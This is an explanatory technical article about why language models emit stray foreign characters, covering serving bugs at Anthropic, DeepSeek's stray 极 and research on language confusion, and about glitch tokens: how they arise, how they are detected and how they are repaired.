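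## Foreign characters in answers: serving faults and unintended language switching

A steering vector can make a model answer an English prompt in fluent Chinese, but foreign characters also appear in answers without steering. Sometimes the network gives a high score to a token from the wrong language. In other cases, the network computes normally, but the software that serves it makes an error afterward. Two incidents from August 2025 show how similar the results can look.

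### Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's answers

Anthropic runs its Claude models on several kinds of chips, including Google's TPUs. On 25 August 2025, the company misconfigured its TPU servers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces the resulting fault to an optimisation for faster generation. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared in their context. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained syntax errors.

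The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. It did not affect Claude on other companies' cloud platforms.

Two other bugs overlapped with this one. The first sent some Sonnet 4 requests, up to 16% at its peak, to servers meant for much longer prompts. The second affected how the software picked candidate tokens for top-p sampling, which Claude normally uses with p at 0.99 or 0.999. To find the candidates quickly, the software used an approximate method that returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations, so the most probable token could be dropped. If the right token has a probability of 0.95 and the runner-up has 0.03, dropping the right token raises the runner-up to 0.6. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. A workaround had hidden this problem until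 engineers removed the workaround on 26 August. Anthropic later switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three bugs produced contradictory complaints. The company has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process and begun running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. A character test would catch a Thai letter in English prose but not a wrong English word. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the commenter Mike Hearn, who criticised the company for relying on broader evaluations instead of tests for individual pieces of code.

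### The character 极 in DeepSeek's code

Users of V3.1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in August 2025, noticed the character 极 ("extreme" or "pole") in the wrong places. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reports that the model often put it into file paths when editing existing files. The extra character makes a path point to a file that does not exist.

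alexchenyu, in *Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ*, describes the same character in the output of a compressed version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. With English prompts of more than 50,000 tokens that contained code or markup, 极 intermittently appeared in the middle of English text.

The proposed causes remain unconfirmed. alexchenyu suspected compression had created a mismatch between the model and its tokeniser, the software that converts text into token numbers and back. Some users suggested that older compressed files had shifted the numbering. But the problem persisted after alexchenyu made sure the tokeniser files came from the same version. Shifting all the numbers would also garble the whole text, whereas this fault occasionally inserted a single character. An error in one compressed file of R1 would not explain why V3.1, which has different weights, produced the same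 character.

In September, DeepSeek released an update, V3.1-Terminus. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V3.1 Terminus model with improved stability* (2025) reported less mixing of Chinese and English and fewer character errors. DeepSeek lists both improvements as aims of the update but doesn't say what caused the faults. The Cursor user wrote that Terminus fixed the problem.

Terminus has the same structure as its predecessor, but without tools it scored 21.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, up from its predecessor's 15.9. This suggests DeepSeek had trained the model further. If the new weights stopped the stray character, at least part of the cause was in the old weights. One user's report is weak evidence that the new weights stopped it, and DeepSeek promised only a reduction.

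### How often models switch languages without a fault

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "language confusion" for unintended output in the wrong language. It can affect a whole answer, some lines or a single word. The term doesn't cover deliberate mixing, such as the abbreviation "AI" in a Japanese sentence.

A study tested 15 languages for language confusion, in which a model writes some or all of its answer in the wrong language. When prompts called for an answer in the same language, Llama 3 70B wrote every line in the right language in only 46% of its answers, and in none of its Korean ones. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 99%. When the prompt was in English and asked for an answer in another language, Llama 3.1's rate fell to 81%. Complex prompts and high temperatures made language confusion worse.

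These early failures were mostly whole lines or answers in English. Stray characters are rarer and have persisted in later models. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team, who developed the Language Confusion Gate, measured them in October 2025 by having models translate from English into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They used only sentences whose reference translations contained no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in the output counted as an error. The table shows the share of answers with at least one stray character.

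| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models that wrote Chinese characters during Anthropic's server fault, wrote none in this test. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote them more often than the earlier V3-0324, whose rate was 0.14%. V3.1 may therefore have been more prone to stray Chinese in general, although the test did not involve code or count 极 separately.

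### Longer embeddings for well-resourced languages

Zhang and colleagues studied language switching in Qwen3-8B by examining "confusion points", positions where the candidates for sampling include a token in a different language from the previous token. The wrong-language token ranked first at 56.74% of these points, though a token in the right language was among the top three at 99.29% of them.

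Greedy decoding hardly helps here. It reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%, probably because it prevents some switches but makes others certain. Suppose a Chinese token has a probability of 0.6 at one point and 0.3 at another. Sampling writes an average of 0.9 Chinese tokens over the two points, while greedy decoding always writes one, at the first.

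Zhang and colleagues found that the output embeddings may explain the high scores. Tokens from languages with plenty of training text tend to have longer embedding vectors, which raises a token's score whenever its embedding points even partly in the same direction as the hidden state.

Suppose a model is writing Hebrew and its hidden state has length 10. Each token's logit is then 10 × the length of the token's embedding × the cosine of the angle between the embedding and the hidden state.

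| Token | Embedding length | Cosine | Logit | Logit if both lengths were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 1.0 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Chinese | 1.3 | 0.42 | 5.46 | 4.20 |

The hidden state is closer in direction to the Hebrew token's embedding (cosine 0.50) than to the Chinese token's (0.42), but the Chinese token scores higher because its embedding is 30% longer. If these were the only two candidates, the Chinese token would have a probability of 61% at temperature 1. If the embeddings were equally long, the Hebrew token would have a probability of 69%. The Chinese token scores higher whenever its embedding is more than 19% longer than the Hebrew one, because 0.50 divided by 0.42 is about 1.19.

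Zhang and colleagues took the longest 5% of real embeddings in each model's vocabulary and counted how many tokens of each script were among them. If embedding length were unrelated to script, this group would include about 5% of each script's tokens. The table also gives the rates of stray characters in translations.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
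| Chinese and Japanese tokens with long embeddings | 10.74% | 6.52% | 4.38% | 0.94% |
| Latin-script tokens with long embeddings | 4.61% | 5.50% | 5.95% | 5.04% |
| Tokens of other scripts with long embeddings | 0.14% | 0.07% | 1.34% | 2.40% |
| Answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters | 4.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Answers with stray Latin letters | 12.1% | 4.4% | 8.4% | 1.0% |

The "other scripts" include Arabic, Hebrew and Thai, and few of their tokens have long embeddings in any of the four models.

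### What embedding length leaves unexplained

The differences between models fit this explanation only partly. Qwen3-8B has the largest share of long Chinese and Japanese embeddings and the most stray characters from those languages, and Gemma 3 12B ranks lowest on both. But Llama 3.1 8B switches to Chinese or Japanese more often than Qwen3-30B-A3B despite having a smaller share of these embeddings. The pattern also doesn't hold for Latin letters, since Qwen3-8B has the smallest share of long Latin embeddings but by far the most stray Latin letters. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, and they differ in many other ways.

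GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, is a clearer exception. None of its Chinese or Japanese tokens have embeddings among the longest 5%, yet it wrote Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.38% of its answers to programming problems in Arabic and Hebrew. Its Chinese embeddings could still be longer than its Arabic and Hebrew ones, because the count covers only the longest 5%.

Zhang and colleagues point out that embedding length cannot explain switches between English and Chinese, which both have long embeddings, or switches between two languages with short ones. It does predict that Thai text will sometimes switch to Chinese, which Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) observed in *SASFT*. When they tested Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in six languages, Thai and Arabic answers switched to Chinese more often than the others. But embedding length does not predict that English text will switch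 to Thai, as happened in some of Claude's answers during the server fault.

A more general problem is that embedding length does not determine when a switch occurs. Long embeddings make it easier for Chinese tokens to outscore Hebrew ones, but they stay the same throughout an answer, including the many positions where the model continues correctly in Hebrew. Only the hidden state changes from one token to the next, so the reason for a switch at a particular point must be there. In the example above, the text would have stayed in Hebrew if the cosine between the hidden state and the Chinese token's embedding had been 0.38 or less.

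### English in the middle layers

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) looked for the cause of unintended language switching in the hidden states of Llama 3 8B, a model trained mainly on English that often answered prompts in other languages in English. They used TunedLens, which converts each layer's hidden state into token scores, to see which tokens scored highest before the final layer. They applied it just before each switch and compared the results with those from answers that stayed in the right language.

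In the early and middle layers, English tokens dominated the top ten in both the successful and the failed answers. In the last few layers, target-language tokens rose steeply in number and probability and overtook English in the successful answers, but they stayed behind English in the failed ones. Both groups used the same output embeddings, so a constant difference in embedding length cannot account for the contrast.

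Nie and colleagues then tested how much the output's language depends on the first wrong token. They replaced that token with the one a multilingually trained version of Llama 3 8B had produced at the same point, then let the original model continue. In a second experiment, they set 100 MLP neurons to zero. The table shows the share of lines in the right language.

| Language | Original model | First wrong token replaced | 100 neurons set to zero |
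|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 34% | 75% | 85% |
| Chinese | 23% | 64% | 89% |
| Korean | 24% | 49% | 40% |
| Russian | 28% | 83% | 89% |
| Average of 14 languages | 36% | 71% | 78% |

Replacing a single token roughly doubled the average because every later token can attend to the replacement. Once an answer contains an English word, more English becomes likely, much as one copy of a phrase makes the next more likely in a repetition loop. The remaining errors show that the model often switched again later.

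The result depends heavily on how the neurons are chosen. Nie and colleagues scored each neuron by how much it raised the probability of the wrong-language token, and found most of the important neurons in the final layers. Switching off the neurons that most often ranked as important left the average at 36%. Switching off those whose importance had fallen most in the multilingual version worked. A neuron that helps produce an English word may also carry part of its meaning, and comparing the two versions helps exclude such neurons. The edit had small side effects. The score on a multilingual reasoning test fell from 46.4 to 44.9, while the text became slightly more predictable for a second model, a common measure of fluency.

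These experiments concern an English-centred model that switches to English when it shouldn't. The results may not apply in the same way to the Qwen models, which were trained on much more Chinese and can insert a single Chinese character into an otherwise correct sentence.

### Language features before a switch

Deng and colleagues studied such insertions with sparse autoencoders. They identified the features most specific to Chinese, then collected answers from five models that had unexpectedly switched to Chinese and aligned the answers at the first Chinese token. In all five models, the average value of the Chinese feature rose over the tokens before the switch. *Qwen-Scope*, which builds on this research, interprets high values as a possible warning that a switch is coming.

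The average covers only answers that switched language, so it does not measure how often the feature rises without a switch following, for example when a Korean answer mentions a Chinese city. Without that rate, we cannot tell how reliable a warning based on the feature would be.

Deng and colleagues tested whether the feature contributes to the switch by subtracting it, multiplied by a strength λ, from the final-layer hidden state at the token just before the first Chinese one. The switching rate fell, and larger values of λ reduced it further. Subtracting an English feature had little effect, so the change depends on which feature is removed and not merely on disturbing the hidden state. In Srivastav's steering experiments, subtracting a language direction at Qwen's final layer also replaced Chinese with English.

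Subtraction at the final layer acts almost directly on token logits. Suppose the feature has a length of 1 and a cosine of 0.3 with the Chinese token from the earlier example, and is at right angles to the Hebrew one. If we ignore the final normalisation, subtracting twice the feature lowers the Chinese logit by 2 × 1.3 × 0.3, or 0.78. This exceeds the Chinese token's lead of 0.46, so the Hebrew token now has the higher logit. The experiment shows that the feature helps raise the logits of Chinese tokens, but not what made the feature rise.

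The calculation also shows that a rise in the Chinese feature adds to a Chinese token's score in proportion to the length of the token's embedding, so the same rise has 30% more effect at a length of 1.3 than at a length of 1. A modest rise may therefore be enough to put a Chinese token first when its embedding is long.

Deng and colleagues needed a large λ, which they attribute to related features in earlier layers. Later layers continue to process what those features add, so a correction at the final layer has to counteract all of it at once. Large corrections or changes to several layers can damage other abilities.

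### Why a sampling fault reveals little about representations

When Qwen3-8B writes a Chinese character in a Hebrew sentence without a software fault, the network has computed a high score for that character from its hidden state, and researchers can trace the score to features, neurons and embeddings. The fault in Claude's servers instead changed the probabilities during token generation. Even if the hidden state strongly favored an English word and gave a Thai letter almost no probability, the faulty software could still rank the Thai letter first, so the character that appeared would depend on the software error.

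Even a purely random error would often produce foreign characters. Claude's vocabulary is not public, but Zhang and colleagues sorted the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary by script.

| Kind of token | Number | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Latin script | 94,666 | 62% |
| Chinese and Japanese | 27,658 | 18% |
| Other scripts | 19,257 | 13% |
| Numbers, punctuation and other symbols | 10,355 | 7% |

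A fault that picked tokens uniformly at random from this vocabulary would produce a character from a non-Latin script 31% of the time. Otherwise, it would produce a wrong word fragment, number or symbol, which could cause a syntax error in code. The faulty software may not have picked tokens uniformly, but the calculation shows that Thai letters can appear in an English answer for reasons unrelated to how the model represents Thai.

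Anthropic's bug in candidate selection was different. If the software drops the most probable token, the output tends to be the second most probable one, which does depend on the hidden state. Such an error would reveal something about the network's other options, although readers could not easily tell which words had been second choices.

Engineers can separate the two kinds of failure by running the same text through a correct copy of the model and checking the probability of the foreign token. A high probability suggests that the weights are the cause, and a negligible one suggests the serving software. The pattern of complaints also helps, because a tendency in the weights should appear wherever the model runs, whereas Claude's foreign characters were confined to certain servers and dates. DeepSeek's 极 appeared in two models, which better fits a tendency in the weights. Testing an uncompressed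 copy of R1 on the same long prompts would show whether compression caused the character to appear or only made it more frequent.

The text after a stray character is more informative about the network than the character itself. The software error may have produced the Thai letter at random, but the network then processes it as part of the context. Claude's frequent recoveries suggest that one stray token was usually not enough to change the language of its answers, whereas in Llama 3 8B the first English token often was enough.

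### Blocking tokens from the wrong script

Since a suitable token nearly always ranks near the top, blocking the unsuitable ones should often be enough. Zhang and colleagues built a small network, the Language Confusion Gate, that does this while the model generates text. At each step, it takes the final hidden state and predicts which kinds of token may come next: Chinese or Japanese, Latin, symbols, or other scripts. The software then removes candidates of the wrong kind before sampling. The model's weights do not change.

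They trained the gate on about 78,000 texts in more than 200 languages, using the model's own predictions as the correct answers. They divided each token's logit by the length of its embedding, then recorded which scripts remained among the leading candidates. To measure the effect of this adjustment, they also trained a gate without it. The table gives the share of translations with stray characters.

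| Model and kind of character | No gate | Gate without length adjustment | Gate with length adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese or Japanese | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Latin | 12.1% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese or Japanese | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Latin | 8.4% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Chinese or Japanese | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Latin | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

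Translation quality hardly changed. The two gates differ only in the adjustment for embedding length, so the adjusted gate's better results are the best evidence that embedding length contributes to language confusion. The unadjusted gate also removed many errors, so a hidden state often contains enough information to identify the right script even when a wrong token has the highest score.

To limit mistakes, the gate always allows the script of the preceding word, and it does not intervene if the model's leading candidates include no token of the kinds the gate predicts. It also never blocks symbols or scripts other than Latin, Chinese and Japanese, because models seldom slip into languages with little training text, so it would let a Thai letter into an English answer. It cannot prevent a switch between English and Spanish either, since both use Latin letters.

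The gate also blocks some useful mixing, such as English product names in Arabic text. In one set of translations, 38.4% of the reference translations contained Latin letters, compared with 46.3% of Qwen3-8B's outputs without the gate and 25.9% with it. When human judges had approved the English in an answer, the gate allowed it 86.7% of the time.

### Training against language mixing

A model can also learn to avoid switching, which makes a separate filter unnecessary. Deng and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning for each language feature that was too active in text of another language:

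penalty = max(0, f − α)

Here f is the feature's current value, before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero, and α is its usual value in the language of the text. If a Chinese feature usually has a value of −2 in Arabic text and rises to 1, the penalty is 3. If it falls to −3, there is no penalty. Zero would be a poor threshold because the feature could rise well above its usual value without exceeding zero.

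They compared this with reinforcement learning that rewards keeping to one language, a method used in training DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the share of answers that unexpectedly contained Chinese.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Added language reward | Penalty on language features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74% | 0.74% | 0.42% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78% | 0.78% | 0.41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81% | 0.66% | 0.22% |

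The reward probably had little effect because it measured the percentage of words in the right language. One Chinese word in a 500-word answer lowers that figure only from 100% to 99.8%. The errors are also so rare that most groups of training answers contain none, the same problem the Qwen team had with repetition loops.

The feature penalty worked less well against Chinese in Qwen3-8B, where the rate fell only from 0.96% to 0.66%, than against Korean, which disappeared from Qwen3-1.7B's answers in one test. Its effect on other abilities was mixed. After training against Chinese, Qwen3-8B's multilingual MMLU score fell from 52.2% to 50.1%, while its score on a programming test rose from 95.9% to 98.3%.

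Language mixing was much more common during the training of DeepSeek-R1 and may have had a different cause there. Zhang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's finding that rewarding consistent language reduced the mixing but made R1 perform somewhat worse. They also cite evidence that models reason less well in languages with little training text. If training rewards only correct final answers, a model may therefore score better by switching partway through its reasoning to a language it reasons better in.

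Suppose a model solves 40% of its problems when it reasons in Hebrew and 60% when it switches to English. Training on correct answers will make the switch more likely, even though no one asked for it. Such a switch may help the model solve the problem, unlike a stray 极 in a file path. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which Yihao Li and others used this effect by training a separate component to predict when mixing English and Chinese will help or harm a model's reasoning.

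## Glitch tokens: inputs the model never learned to read

A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that a model handles wrongly when it appears in the input, usually because the token was almost absent from the training text. The model may mistake it for another word, ignore it, or stop answering. Stray Chinese characters are a problem in the output instead, where the model writes them in places they do not belong.

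### How " SolidGoldMagikarp" turned up

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found such tokens while working on a method for generating prompts that make a model produce a chosen word. The method searches the space of input embeddings. To see how this space was organised, they sorted the embeddings of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each. They expected typical members of each cluster but kept finding the same few odd strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (A leading space is part of the token.)

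When asked to repeat these strings, ChatGPT returned "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan". An instruction-following version of GPT-3 gave stranger replies. It replied that it could not hear the user, substituted other words, or answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." For " attRot", it spelled out letters and eventually kept repeating "b y e l l o w".

Some replies varied even at temperature 0. The token " guiActiveUn" produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the model was so uncertain that several replies had nearly equal scores, and tiny rounding errors determined which one appeared. This fits later measurements showing that small numerical differences change greedy output when the top two tokens are almost tied.

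They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, and retesting those with ChatGPT left 374. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused". Most are fragments of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". The other 133, about 0.3% of the vocabulary, caused the stalling, insults and unrelated words.

### Two different training texts

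Developers build a model's vocabulary before they train the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a large sample of text, and makes that pair a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. A string that occurs thousands of times on a single website can therefore get its own token. If the developers then train the model on more carefully selected text, the token stays in the vocabulary but rarely appears in the training text.

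OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, shows how rare some of these tokens are. It consists of 20,610 files.

| Token | Files that contain it | Where the string comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "EStreamFrame" | 0 | a software library for the games platform Steam |
| "assetsadobe" | 0 | image addresses on nature.org |
| " UCHIJ" | 5 | crash reports from the game Minecraft |
| " practition" | 13 | misspellings and broken lines |
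| "@#&" | 25 | censored swearing, and one script for a Minecraft add-on |
| a long run of "ÃÂ" | 26 | garbled comments on archive.org |
| ".[" | 20,604 | mostly reference marks in Wikipedia articles |

The merging method had to create the token " practition" before it could build " practitioner". The shorter token then stayed in the vocabulary, although almost every occurrence in real text became part of the longer one. Similarly, " TheNitrome" was a step towards " TheNitromeFan", which is next to it in GPT-2's token list. A commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post traced " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and several others to a single list of usernames.

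Rarity does not explain every case. The token ".[" appears in nearly every file, yet GPT-3 also mishandled it. It usually comes between a sentence and a reference number, so a model has few chances to learn to treat it as a string that someone might ask about. GPT-2 also seems to have learned to ignore some glitch tokens. When a long run of "ÃÂ" interrupted the phrase "Paris is the capital of", both recorded continuations were still about a capital, although only one mentioned France.

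### Where the embeddings lie

During training, the prediction error changes the input embeddings of only those tokens that appear in the current text. A token that never appears keeps its random initial embedding unless the developers use weight decay, as many do. Weight decay multiplies weights by slightly less than 1 at each step. With a typical learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, the factor is 0.99997, so an embedding that receives no other updates shrinks to about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps.

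Output embeddings change even for tokens that never appear, because the model gives every token some probability at every position. In the simplest form of training, each step changes a token's output embedding by

change = η × (y − p) × h

Here η is the learning rate, h is the final hidden state, p is the probability the model gave the token, and y is 1 if the token came next and 0 otherwise. For a token absent from the training text, y is always 0, so each step moves its output embedding away from the current hidden state, which lowers the token's score in similar contexts. The steps become smaller as p falls. All absent tokens move in roughly the same direction, so their output embeddings become alike.

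GPT-2 uses one table for both input and output embeddings, so the input embeddings of its absent tokens move too. GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, has separate tables. This difference could explain why Rumbelow and Watkins found the glitch tokens near the average of all embeddings in GPT-J but unusually far from it in GPT2-xl. It is not the whole explanation, because they first found these tokens near the average in the smallest GPT-2, which also has a single table.

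In either case, the embeddings of unused tokens look unusual, so researchers can find candidates without running the model. The best-known method of this kind, from Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), picks out tokens with unusually short embeddings and then checks each one by asking the model to repeat it. The repetition test is essential because an embedding's length also depends on the training settings and on how common the token is, so length alone cannot prove that a token is under-trained.

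### Searching for uncertainty instead

In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for tokens that make a model uncertain. They asked the model to repeat a token, supplied the start of the answer up to the opening quotation mark, and measured the entropy of its prediction for the next token. A model that can read the token puts nearly all the probability on one answer, so the entropy is close to zero. The average entropy was higher for glitch tokens in all ten models they tested.

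Measuring every token this way takes one run of the model per token. GlitchMiner saves runs by estimating the entropy H of nearby tokens from its gradient, which gives the rate at which entropy changes as the embedding moves in each direction:

H(new token) ≈ H(current token) + gradient · (new embedding − current embedding)

The estimate is reliable only over short distances, so the search considers the 32 nearest tokens, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. A token counts as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it with each of the three prompts. The table gives the number of confirmed glitch tokens among the first 2,000 candidates from each method.

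| Model | Short embeddings (Magikarp) | Entropy search (GlitchMiner) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 186 | 532 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 130 | 302 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 935 | 1,164 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 983 | 1,089 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 496 | 516 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of all ten models | 886 | 980 |

On average, 49% of GlitchMiner's candidates were real glitch tokens, compared with 44% for Magikarp, the simpler method. Most of the advantage comes from a few models, especially Llama 2. In Llama 3.1 8B, Magikarp found 664 glitch tokens in its first 1,000 candidates to GlitchMiner's 568, but fell behind in the second thousand. Short embeddings are evidently a good guide to the most obvious glitch tokens, while the entropy search finds more of the others.

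These figures do not show how many glitch tokens either method missed. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) tested nearly all of Llama 2 7B's vocabulary with a single prompt and counted 4,743 failures among 31,771 tokens. That total is much higher partly because one failure was enough to count a token, whereas Wu and colleagues required three.

### What DeepSeek's models substitute

GlitchMiner needs access to a model's weights to compute gradients. A survey from January 2025, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, instead tested DeepSeek-V3 through its public interface. Many of V3's roughly 128,000 tokens are fragments of Chinese characters, because a character takes several bytes and the tokeniser can split it anywhere. The survey discarded these and most other non-standard characters, which left 70,698 tokens, so it does not cover most of the model's Chinese vocabulary.

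The author then sent each remaining token to the model twice, in slightly different formats. According to Willison (2025), the instruction was "Repeat the requested string and nothing else." The author removed trivial differences, such as added spaces, and examined the remaining failures by hand. The survey probably missed some glitch tokens, because a quotation mark next to a string can change how the tokeniser splits it, in which case the model never receives the token being tested.

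Many failures were fragments that normally occur only inside a longer word. The more interesting ones preserved part of the original:

| Token | What DeepSeek-V3 substituted |
|---|---|
| " Nameeee" | emoji, symbols, or acronyms containing an M |
| "everydaycalculation" | "percentcalc", "VisualFractions" and other names related to teaching mathematics |
| "CategoryTreeLabel" | "Categorize", or words in Filipino and Greek |
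| "kasarangang" | "temperature", "°C", or words beginning with K |
| "asarangang" | "Angstrom", "angle" and other words beginning with A |

"Kasarangang" means "moderate" in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and Cebuano Wikipedia often uses it to describe temperatures. The model had evidently learned something about the word's usual context without learning to reproduce the word. It could not have associated the token with temperatures if the token's embedding were completely untrained, so such tokens must have appeared at least occasionally in the training text.

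Fan and colleagues report similar errors in DeepSeek-V3-0324, an updated version from March 2025. It repeated "Azalera" as "saysay" and "ennettuna" as "abcabcabcabc", and it gave the length of the nine-letter "Kapunoang" as 3. When asked to spell "ispiele", it wrote "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". The string is the end of the German word "Beispiele", which means "examples", so here too the model had retained the meaning better than the spelling.

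R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, has the same vocabulary but failed differently. When the message consisted only of a glitch token, R1 often responded as if the user had posed a very specific mathematics problem, perhaps because its training contained so many of them that one is a likely guess when the message carries almost no information. With other tokens, such as "MentionsView", R1 kept revising its guess about what the string was.

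R1 also sometimes misread " Nameeee" as the marker that ends its reasoning, which interrupted the reasoning and confused the model. V3 could read this marker as ordinary text, but R1 could not. When R1 took over a conversation in which V3 had already identified the marker, R1 recognised it and tried to end its reasoning. Since the reasoning was already over, R1 treated each attempt as a new user message and replied to itself endlessly. The marker is common in R1's training, so this failure came from the marker's special function, not from a lack of training.

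### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models still have glitch tokens, but how many depends on the definition. In *GlitchPatch* (2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues tested every token in ten models with three tasks from their earlier paper, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026). The model had to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. They called a token a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks.

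| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens that failed at least one task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 12.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 13.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 13.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 17.2% |

These rates are about 50 times the 0.3% that Rumbelow and Watkins found, but most of the difference probably comes from the stricter test. A model receives a token as a single unit and has to learn its spelling indirectly, so it can understand a token but fail to spell it or count its letters. Each of the ten models failed only the counting task on between 15% and 29% of its flagged tokens. The two Llama models share a vocabulary, yet the smaller one failed on 6,148 more tokens. The failures therefore depend on the model's capability as well as on which tokens are in its vocabulary.

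Changing how the tokeniser splits a string provides better evidence that the token itself is often the problem. Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with smaller, familiar tokens that spell the same text, and left the model unchanged. On average, 85% of the glitch tokens then passed all three tasks. Some of the gain came from splitting, which makes a string easier to spell, but the repair rate was still 82% among tokens that had failed the simple repetition task.

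The replacement has to be specific to each token. Deleting the merging rules that create glitch tokens repaired 41% of them in Qwen3.8-27B but raised the overall failure rate from 11.9% to 12.7%, because the tokeniser needs some of these fragments to build ordinary tokens, such as "rastructure" for "Infrastructure". Choosing the best split for each token avoided this side effect. In five models, it also raised accuracy on questions, copying and code completion involving glitch tokens from 45.2% to 67.8%.

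Fan and colleagues repaired the model instead. They found that activations for glitch and normal tokens differed most in the MLPs of the later layers, so they added small trained components there that switch on only when the input contains a glitch token. This repaired 87% of glitch tokens on average across five models. In Tang and colleagues' tests on ten models, the same method repaired 71%. Fan and colleagues' figure may be higher because their training data included the prompt from their detection test.

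Better training also reduces the number of glitch tokens. Fan and colleagues counted 2,539 in version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1,020 in version 0.3. They attribute the drop to larger and more varied training data.

Some strange replies to short prompts don't involve glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues list Claude Opus 5 as an affected model, but the post they cite, Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), describes replies to the words "see the below" followed by a dash. This is a different failure, because those words are ordinary English. Hruss suggests that Claude continued the user's message as if it were unfinished.

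### What leftover tokens reveal about training data

A vocabulary partially records the text used to build it, and companies often publish the vocabulary but keep that text secret. According to a comment titled *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, about a third of the Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary are spam. The commenter guesses that OpenAI built the vocabulary before cleaning the data. If so, the tokens show what OpenAI collected but not what it used to train the model.

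OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 share a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens with GPT-OSS, whose weights are public. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) uses the lengths of GPT-OSS's embeddings to infer which tokens its training text contained. A separate group of very short embeddings suggests which tokens were hardly trained. This analysis helped identify a glitch token in GPT-5, whose own weights are secret. When asked to repeat the token "ауааԥсыра", an Abkhaz word, GPT-5 wrote a Malayalam word for "people".

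Finke also concludes that GPT-5's training text included phrases from adult websites. A commenter on the post objects that many factors affect the length of an embedding and recommends controlled experiments before drawing such a conclusion. A short embedding suggests disuse only if weight decay applied to the input embeddings and the model has separate input and output tables. A correct explanation of an obscure phrase is stronger evidence, because the model must have learned the meaning somewhere, though not necessarily from the website where the phrase originated.

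### Do perturbed models drift towards glitch tokens?

There is plenty of evidence that a glitch token in the input causes odd output. Some accounts combine this with a second claim, that a model perturbed in some other way will tend to produce glitch tokens. The evidence for that claim is weak, and the way models learn gives a reason to expect the opposite.

Training only lowers the scores of tokens that are absent from the training text, so glitch tokens should be among the least likely outputs. This may be part of why models cannot repeat them. Even if a model recognised the token in its input, it would still have a strong learned tendency not to write it.

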